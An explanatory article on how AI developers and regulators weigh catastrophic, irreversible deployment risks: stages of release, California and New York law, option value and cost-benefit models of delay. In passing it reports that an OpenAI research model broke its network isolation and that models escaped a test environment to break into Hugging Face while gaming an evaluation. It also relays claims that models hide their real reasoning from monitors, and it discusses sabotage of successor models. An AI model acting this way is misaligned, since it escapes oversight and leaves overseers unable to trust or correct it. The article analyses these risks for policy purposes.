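# How AI developers and regulators weigh catastrophic, irreversible deployment risks

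## What is being decided, and by whom

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build these models. The work starts with a training run, weeks or months of computation that set the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. The company can then deploy the model internally, to its own staff, or externally, to customers and the public. Most of that use is helpful or harmless. But developers, legislators and many researchers think that some models, now or soon, could contribute to very large and irreversible harm, meaning harm that is impossible to undo or far harder to undo than to avoid. Someone therefore has to decide whether to train a model and whether to use it, sell it, give it away or leave it unused.

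In late 2026, that decision became an open dispute inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed people who said that both firms hold unreleased models far stronger than anything they sell. The sources said that staff disagree about whether to release such models, keep them in-house, or stop training new ones. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but the companies' on-the-record replies are at least consistent with them. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back even if doing so harms its own interests.

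### The points at which a developer can stop

The earliest decision point is before the training run, when a company that cancels loses only time and whatever it spent on preparation. The risk is higher once the run is under way, because training no longer consists only of feeding text to a model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions, often with working software tools, and is rewarded for those that succeed. It can therefore do damage before anyone has chosen to use it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company now cuts its frontier training environments off from the internet. If nothing has leaked out, a developer can delete a finished model and be roughly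 back where it began, apart from the money spent. If someone has stolen the weights, they can keep their copy permanently, even after the developer deletes the model.

Internal use comes next. The company can quickly cut off its own staff's access, but it is harder to withdraw the work the model has already done, such as code in the company's systems, research results, and tests and training material for the next model. Anthropic's published framework for severe risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), addresses sabotage at this stage. A model used heavily at an AI company might tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. The policy mentions in passing that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. That seems right, since engineers can usually repair a flaw once they have found it.

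A developer can then give access to a few chosen outsiders. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, withholding it from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes "limited deployment" to vetted and trustworthy outside parties from "controlled deployment" to a small percentage of ordinary product users. A percentage cap reduces the number of users but, unlike vetting, does not lower the chance that a given user means harm. Under either arrangement, the developer can close the accounts but cannot take back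 what people made or learned while they had access.

With general release, anyone can sign up to use the model, but the weights stay on machines the company controls, so it can still tighten its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. Withdrawal doesn't remove what the model has already produced, so a user who obtained working attack software from it would still have that software. By then, many people will also have had the chance to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

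Publishing the weights is the last step, and the developer cannot undo it. Anyone can copy an open-weights model, run it on private hardware and train it further until it stops refusing requests. Meta plans its tests for such releases around an adversary who can do this. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can publish a warning or a safer version, but existing copies of the old one will keep working.

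This ladder runs from few users to many, so it is a good guide to misuse but a poor one to accidents with the AI system itself. Meta likewise expects chemical, biological and cyber harm mostly through released models, but thinks loss of control may be about as likely with any type of deployment, including internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This matters to the dispute inside the companies, where some insiders favour in-house use as a compromise. The word "deploy" can also hide the risk of internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses it only for giving a model to third parties. A company could therefore run a model across its whole research operation without having deployed it, although the Act's duties do extend to internal use, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September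 2025* (2025) shows.

### The parties

Very few people inside the companies make these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve a decision first only in special cases. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk have the power to approve a model, and the board has general oversight of compliance. Ordinary employees have no vote, but Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of them, and both companies have channels for anonymous complaints.

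Government evaluators have become involved more recently. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the request of the Trump administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal, who relays a report by The Information. The executive order behind the review only asks certain companies to submit new models voluntarily. If the report is accurate, officials were in practice deciding which customers got access, even though they had no apparent legal veto.

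Regulators have legal powers, but these are narrower. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither office issues licences for models. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes both laws as concerned more with transparency and reporting than with restricting deployment. Courts are even less involved in deployment decisions. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, so a judge may one day rule on whether a developer broke the law, but most likely long after the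 model went into use.

No international body has a say in these decisions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on November 23, 2026 to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, Business Standard reported. For now, the developer decides at all five points, and governments can ask, advise and sometimes punish.

### The harms they fear

Biological and chemical weapons come first in most company frameworks. Anthropic distinguishes two dangers. The first is that a model might significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known type of weapon. The second is that it might replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new one. The public sign of concern in 2026 is a precaution rather than a measurement of the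 danger. Anthropic's July policy commits the company to keep or strengthen its existing protections against such use, including classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges) and controls on who may be exempted from them.

Large cyberattacks are the second fear. Meta worries about models that break into normally defended networks at far lower cost than human attackers, models that find and exploit unknown flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find, and fraud on a very large scale. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Developers do not all list the same harms. The table of capability thresholds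 in Anthropic's policy, for example, has no row for cyberattacks.

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems powerful enough to matter in the real world, and have no practical way to regain that ability. Nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to that, since OpenAI noticed the September breach and stopped the work. A more worrying claim, if true, comes from Mills's sources, who say that some advanced models leave their real reasoning out of the written record that monitors rely on to catch bad behaviour early, or put a misleading story in its place.

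Another concern is that models could speed up AI research until new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic treats its threshold for this risk as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. It also treats the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, with two years' progress made in one, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration looks likely. Business Standard reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It also reported that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened. The code figures are the company's own, and a large volume of code is weak evidence of faster research, but they do show how much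 of the development process already involves the models being assessed.

### How large is catastrophic?

Everyone in this debate speaks of catastrophic risk, and they mean very different amounts of harm. In SB 53 the term has a number attached. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, as the text in AGORA sets out:

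- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

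An event that meets the statute's damage threshold may still fall outside its definition. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack a hospital network, directs it at every step, and causes $3 billion in damage. The damage is large enough, but the clause on cyberattacks requires an absence of meaningful human oversight, so on its plain wording it would not cover this attack. Ten thousand small frauds that add up to the same sum would probably fail the requirement that the damage come from a single incident. The statute also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk.

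The threshold of 50 people is also arbitrary. The California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft lists a threshold of more than 100 people, and an Assembly analysis of a later version lists 50. New York lowered its threshold too. Its original law used the term "critical harm", with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, and the amended law adopts California's term and its threshold of 50, as Cooley explains. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, uses other figures to determine which companies it covers: more than 10^26 computing operations in training and, for the heavier duties, more than $500 million in annual revenue. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion only define which risks those companies must treat as catastrophic.

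Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" differently from California. The first footnote of its policy says the term refers generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. The footnote contains no figure, but a later one gives some idea of scale. For new biological and chemical weapons, the company has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions, so this threshold is roughly a hundred thousand times higher than California's.

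So a developer could truthfully say that its model poses little catastrophic risk as the policy defines it, even if the same model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 53's numerical definition is easier to enforce, and outsiders can check a claim against it. The policy's plain-meaning definition keeps the focus on outcomes from which there might be no recovery, but it leaves the company to judge which outcomes qualify.

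### Why ordinary product safety fits badly

Societies already have a way of handling dangerous products. A car maker studies crash records, estimates how often a part fails, recalls defective cars, and compensates the injured. This works because failures happen often enough to measure, and society can recover from each one.

Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it meets two conditions. First, without general-purpose AI, the outcome could not currently be brought about at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker. Second, its effects must be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The first condition almost guarantees that there are no past cases from which to calculate a failure rate. The second means that a recall would come too late and the developer would get no second attempt with a corrected design.

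Near misses provide a little evidence about catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and from January 2027 the office will produce a yearly summary, so some record will build up. Engineers can learn from the Hugging Face break-in how models get out of a test environment, but nobody can use it to estimate how often an escape would end in mass death.

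Consent is the other difficulty. Someone who buys a motorcycle knows roughly how dangerous it is and enjoys riding it. Motorcycles also hit pedestrians, who never agreed to the risk, but the number of victims stays small and the law can make the rider or the manufacturer pay. A pandemic that began with a model's help would reach people who had never used the model or heard of the company, in countries whose governments had no part in the decision to deploy it. It could easily cost more than the developer is worth.

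## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In debates about AI, "irreversible" can describe a developer's action, a harm to a victim, or a change in how a society works. A decision can be irreversible in one of these senses but not the others, and this affects how much anyone gains by waiting.

Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible act, and this is just as true of a harmless model as of a dangerous one.

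A reversible act can still cause irreversible harm. Suppose a company runs a model on its own servers, and a customer uses it to bring down a hospital's network, causing patients to die. The company can close the account within minutes, but this only protects people who would have been harmed later. Being able to cut off access therefore helps a lot when harm comes from a series of small incidents, but very little when the first incident is a pandemic.

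Irreversible social change can happen without anyone deciding on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Schools would still be physically able to block them, but by then teachers may have rebuilt their courses around them. Going back would be even harder for a power company that had let go of everyone able to run the grid without AI. It gets a little harder with every year of use, so no single day is clearly the last chance to stop.

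### Paying to keep a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two papers brought the idea into the economics of irreversible decisions in 1974. In one of them, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness that someone wants to develop before anyone knows how much people will value it in its natural state. An owner who waits can still build after learning that few people care about the wilderness, but an owner who builds can't restore it after learning that many do. Waiting is therefore worth something beyond the wilderness's present value, and Arrow and Fisher called this the quasi-option value.

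In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who would be equally happy with 50 francs or a coin flip that pays 100 francs or nothing.

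According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more, all together. A numerical example shows why. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and releasing it now yields a benefit of 100 units if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is not. Waiting reduces the benefit of a safe model to 90. If a test shows that the model is unsafe, the developer scraps it and ends up with zero.

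| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 95% × 100 − 5% × 1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 95% × 90 − 5% × 1,000 | 35.5 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the bad cases | 95% × 90 − 2.5% × 1,000 | 60.5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 95% × 90 | 85.5 |
| Release now, if 50 would repair the harm | 95% × 100 − 5% × 50 | 92.5 |

A developer that forgets about the test will compare 45 for releasing now with 35.5 for waiting and release immediately, which is the mistake Henry described. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 85.5 instead of 35.5, and the difference of 50 is the quasi-option value.

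Waiting beats immediate release even with a weak test, as long as it catches more than 19% of the bad cases. But false alarms reduce the test's value. If the test that catches half the bad cases also led the developer to scrap more than about 18% of the safe models, immediate release would be better.

If the harm can be repaired for 50 units, releasing now becomes the better choice, worth 92.5 compared with 85.5 for waiting for a perfect test. A company shipping an ordinary app with a few bugs is in roughly this situation, so releasing first and fixing later makes good sense there.

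The theory applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a model's weights is close to one. It is harder to apply to a service that can expand gradually. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the argument for holding back can fail if people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time, but that it holds if information is worth more to those who have kept more flexibility. The second condition seems plausible for AI, because a warning about a model is more useful to a company that can still withdraw it.

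The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied option value to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). His rule for irreversible harms, which he kept separate from his rule for catastrophic ones, is that regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible loss is should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later, but no more than the option is worth. In the example, the developer should give up at most about 53 of the 100 units to wait for a perfect test, and at most about 26 to wait for the test that catches half the bad cases. The rule also applies to the costs of a policy, which the OECD points out can be irreversible too. A country that builds an expensive safeguard and then finds it didn't need one can't get the money back.

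### How fast a whole economy should adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman model how a new technology spreads through an economy, rather than a single decision. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and may be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it look less likely.

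Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the best policy in their model is to adopt the new technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years.

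The rule behind that result is fairly simple. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, as in the example, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is therefore the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The bracket is a stuck sector's loss from then on, discounted at the rate ρ. It equals the output the sector would have had from the old technology, plus damage of δ times its new output, minus the new output itself.

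If η is zero, the right side is zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. So all of the delay comes from the possibility of getting stuck with the new technology. The planner in the model has no particular dislike of risk.

Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. When the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of 40. One reason is that the damage grows along with the capabilities. The other is that a fast-growing technology brings most of its benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of the total. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt more.

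These numbers are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about them. The model is also better suited to large economic and social damage than to extinction. In its worst case, a sector does yearly damage worth five times its output. The paper assumes that extra output could offset this damage, which may not be true of existential risk. The model does show that caution can follow from ordinary economics, without any special dislike of risk or technology.

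### Whether waiting brings knowledge

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, and the results depend heavily on this assumption. With their numbers, the rule above implies that no sector should adopt the slower-growing version of the technology for roughly the first 18 years. Over that period, the estimated chance of a disaster from misuse falls from 20% to about 9%, even though nobody is using the technology.

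Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable, but recognising them with no adoption at all is much harder, and they leave learning through early use to future work.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which greater use makes a harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, does damage of 50 per period if it is harmful, and has a 25% chance of being harmful. Using it for one period loses 2.5 on average. But a period of full use also reveals whether it is harmful, and the regulator withdraws it if it is. Ignoring discounting, the second period is then worth 7.5 on average, which brings the expected total to 5, so the regulator should try the technology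 despite the expected loss in the first period.

This depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the technology. If full adoption is permanent, it loses 2.5 in both periods. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should slow adoption in order to learn, while a pessimistic one may still gain from a limited trial.

Developers make a similar argument for what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in modest steps, watching what people do with them, and making corrections before the next step. OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example. The argument is strongest for harms that depend on how large numbers of people behave. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of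 workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory tests cannot reproduce the effects on a generation of pupils, and a team of testers cannot find as many ways past a model's safeguards as millions of users can.

However, learning from mistakes requires surviving them. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They learned from the error, but the fallout exposed more than a thousand other people to serious radiation and caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed.

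The earlier example shows when a trial is a good substitute for a test. Suppose the developer first releases the model to 1% of its users, and the trial reveals any fault, with the same loss from delay as before. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, a bad model does 10 units of damage during the trial instead of 1,000, and the plan is worth 85, almost as much as the perfect test. If one malicious user among that 1% can cause the full damage, the plan is worth only 35.5, which is less than releasing the model to everyone at once. The harm from a model that could help someone start a pandemic is not proportional to the number of users, unlike most harm from fraud or bad homework.

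In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans proposes small-scale experiments that identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is sensible where a small experiment can do only limited damage. For biological weapons, it means experiments in which nobody gets a working weapon, such as tests by vetted specialists, so the learning would take place in the laboratory rather than through deployment.

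Another weakness of iterative deployment is that each step provides evidence mainly about the model that people used, while the next decision is always about its successor. Two years without a disaster provide a lot of evidence about the models used in that time, but less about a successor with an ability that none of them had.

Laboratory tests can be uninformative too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass barely helps distinguish them. Such tests are better at separating terrible systems from passable ones. Bostrom still finds that they raise the expected value of waiting, because a developer can launch early after repeated passes and hold back after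 repeated failures. He adds that this only works if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

Delay alone isn't enough. A company that delays a model for six months but spends the time on marketing will be no better able to judge whether to release it. Governments can waste time too. *Radical Optionality* describes their dilemma: if they act too early, they may lock in badly designed rules, and if they act too late, they may have lost the chance for meaningful control. It concludes that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now. This seems right, since a government can make little use of an option to intervene later if it has no one who can understand the test results.

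### Deaths from delay

So far, the only losses from waiting have been money or convenience, but waiting can also lead to deaths. If delaying advanced AI delays a cure for a disease by two years, the deaths from that disease in those two years are also irreversible.

Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on risks to humanity's survival, builds his 2026 paper on this point. He considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might cure all diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares building such a system to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

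His simplest calculation supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

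Bostrom's 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and he doesn't offer it as an acceptable risk. The more realistic choice is when to launch. If safety work can lower the risk in the meantime, some delay is often best, typically a single-digit number of years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work goes slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon falls far enough, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little.

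He also thinks that researchers will learn most once they have the finished system. He expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. This advice assumes that a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. A model at OpenAI broke through its network isolation in September 2026, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, even though the model was far from superintelligent.

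These models also overstate the death rate. To arrive at 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. In reality, most deaths are among the old, and 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population rather than 2.5%. The difference affects how much a short delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a launch has a 10% risk of killing everyone, and the aim is to give people alive today the best chance of reaching a successful launch. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.7% at Bostrom's death rate, or below about 9.3% at the actual rate.

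Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a ten-year delay would prevent very few. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight will therefore accept a much longer delay than these models suggest.

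Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom includes a model in which extra years are worth less to people who already expect many, and it leads to somewhat longer delays. But the model doesn't account for what people want for their descendants or whether they consent to the risk. Unlike a patient facing heart surgery, they could not individually refuse it. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched such a system, and he points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

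*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter predicted that people would use its surgery metaphor to make acceleration sound desirable, even though the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he would not, all things considered, endorse this way of evaluating the choice, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view. Read that way, the paper establishes the fairly modest point that delay harms some people and that an argument for waiting is incomplete if it gives them no weight.

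Delay can also close off choices. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, and a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump once the pause ended. All of these are possible, but they are much stronger objections to long or badly enforced pauses across the whole field than to one company's decision to spend another three months testing.

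Withholding one model for three months delays a life-saving cure by three months only if the lack of that model was holding up the cure, and new medicines have to go through long clinical trials in any case. A developer can also give medical researchers supervised access to a model it withholds from everyone else.

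## Weighing expected benefits against expected harms

Cost-benefit analysis is the usual way to reduce a risky choice to a single number. A developer or regulator who uses it to decide about an AI model has to accept four premises:

- It is possible to list the outcomes that matter.
- Each outcome has a probability.
- One scale, such as money or years of life, can measure all of them.
- The best choice is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of every outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

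Suppose that going ahead brings a gain of B if all goes well and a loss of L if there is a catastrophe, both compared with not going ahead. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p) × B − p × L. This is zero when

p = B / (B + L)

and that value of p is the break-even probability. Below it, going ahead has the higher expected value, and above it, holding back does. In the earlier release example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Bostrom's limit of 97% comes from the same formula, with a gain of 1,360 years of life and a loss of 40.

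To use the formula, people need to know only whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. When the possible loss L is far larger than the gain, doubling L roughly halves the highest probability of catastrophe worth accepting. But the formula compares going ahead only with never going ahead, so it leaves out the option value of waiting.

### Putting a price on a risk of death

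Most people balk at weighing human lives on the same scale as other benefits and harms. Economists do this by asking how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, rather than how much they would accept in return for certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of around $10 million.

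In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the US is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what the person consumes in it. The ratio is above one because someone who dies loses essentials such as food and shelter as well as the least important things they would have bought.

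The dollar value placed on a life may be too low for large risks. Many people would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000, but few would accept a 1-in-2 risk for $5 million, although the price per unit of risk is the same.

Some regulators have moved away from converting benefits into money. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop doing this for the health benefits of its air-pollution rules while it considered other techniques, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency said the figures had made the benefits look more certain than they were. That may be true, but compliance costs are still given in dollars, and readers who see a dollar figure only for the costs can easily treat the benefits as zero.

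### How much risk a richer world could justify

In a simplified example loosely based on Jones's paper, life at present consumption is worth 6 units and death is worth zero. AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by ten or kills everyone. The potential loss is therefore 6 units, but the potential gain depends on how quickly extra consumption stops mattering to people who already have a lot.

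Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, written γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Life is then worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. A tenfold increase in consumption raises the value of life from 6 to 8.3, so the break-even risk is 2.3/8.3, or about 28%.

If γ is 2, life is worth 7 − 1/c. That is again 6 today, but only 6.9 after a tenfold increase in c, so the break-even risk falls to 0.9/6.9, or about 13%. More money beyond that adds little, because life can never be worth more than 7 units.

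| Consumption multiplied by | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| Any amount, without limit | approaches 100% | never above 1 in 7 |

The promise of unimaginable wealth is a strong argument for taking risks under logarithmic utility. It is a weak one if γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, because a tenfold increase in wealth then provides nine-tenths of the utility that any increase could add.

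### Jones's two models

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of use carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption. It is about 6 in the US today, and it rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less to gain. The best time to stop is when v(c) reaches g/δ.

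Jones assumes a very fast growth rate of 10% a year and tries annual extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are completely made up. With a 1% risk, people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), that takes 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer, and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years. With a 2% risk, the threshold falls to five times consumption. A year of life is already worth six times consumption, so people should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ.

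Jones's second model replaces the yearly extinction risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year in one case and immediately becomes infinite in another, which he calls a singularity. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

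| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, the singularity figure is exactly half the 1-in-7 ceiling in the simplified example, because people in the second model would get richer anyway. With 2% growth and Jones's discounting of the future, they would get half of the possible benefit of wealth without taking any risk.

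Jones thinks the almost-logarithmic results are hard to believe. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. He also notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. Together these seem fair reasons to prefer the lower rows, though they mean judging an assumption partly by its result.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than extra money does. In his model, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, even without any extra consumption, and that is enough to justify a 25% risk. Extra years lose their value more slowly than extra dollars, and they are measured in the same units as the lives at stake. Bostrom's high risk limits also come from longer lives.

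However, the comparison assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would bring some of the same improvement, AI's contribution would be smaller and the acceptable risk lower. Jones's paper also leaves out the option of delaying AI to make it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds that option. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the results showed that pausing first was best in some cases.

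Jones acknowledges another limitation, that his models treat a certainty that 10% of people will die as equal to a 10% chance that everyone will. Each person faces the same odds either way, but many people think extinction is worse and would set a stricter limit.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

If AI is coming anyway, society still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. To limit deaths, the US reduced economic activity, in effect spending about 4% of its GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

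How much to spend depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which would materialise after ten years. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, and with no weight given to future generations, he calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third, mostly where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

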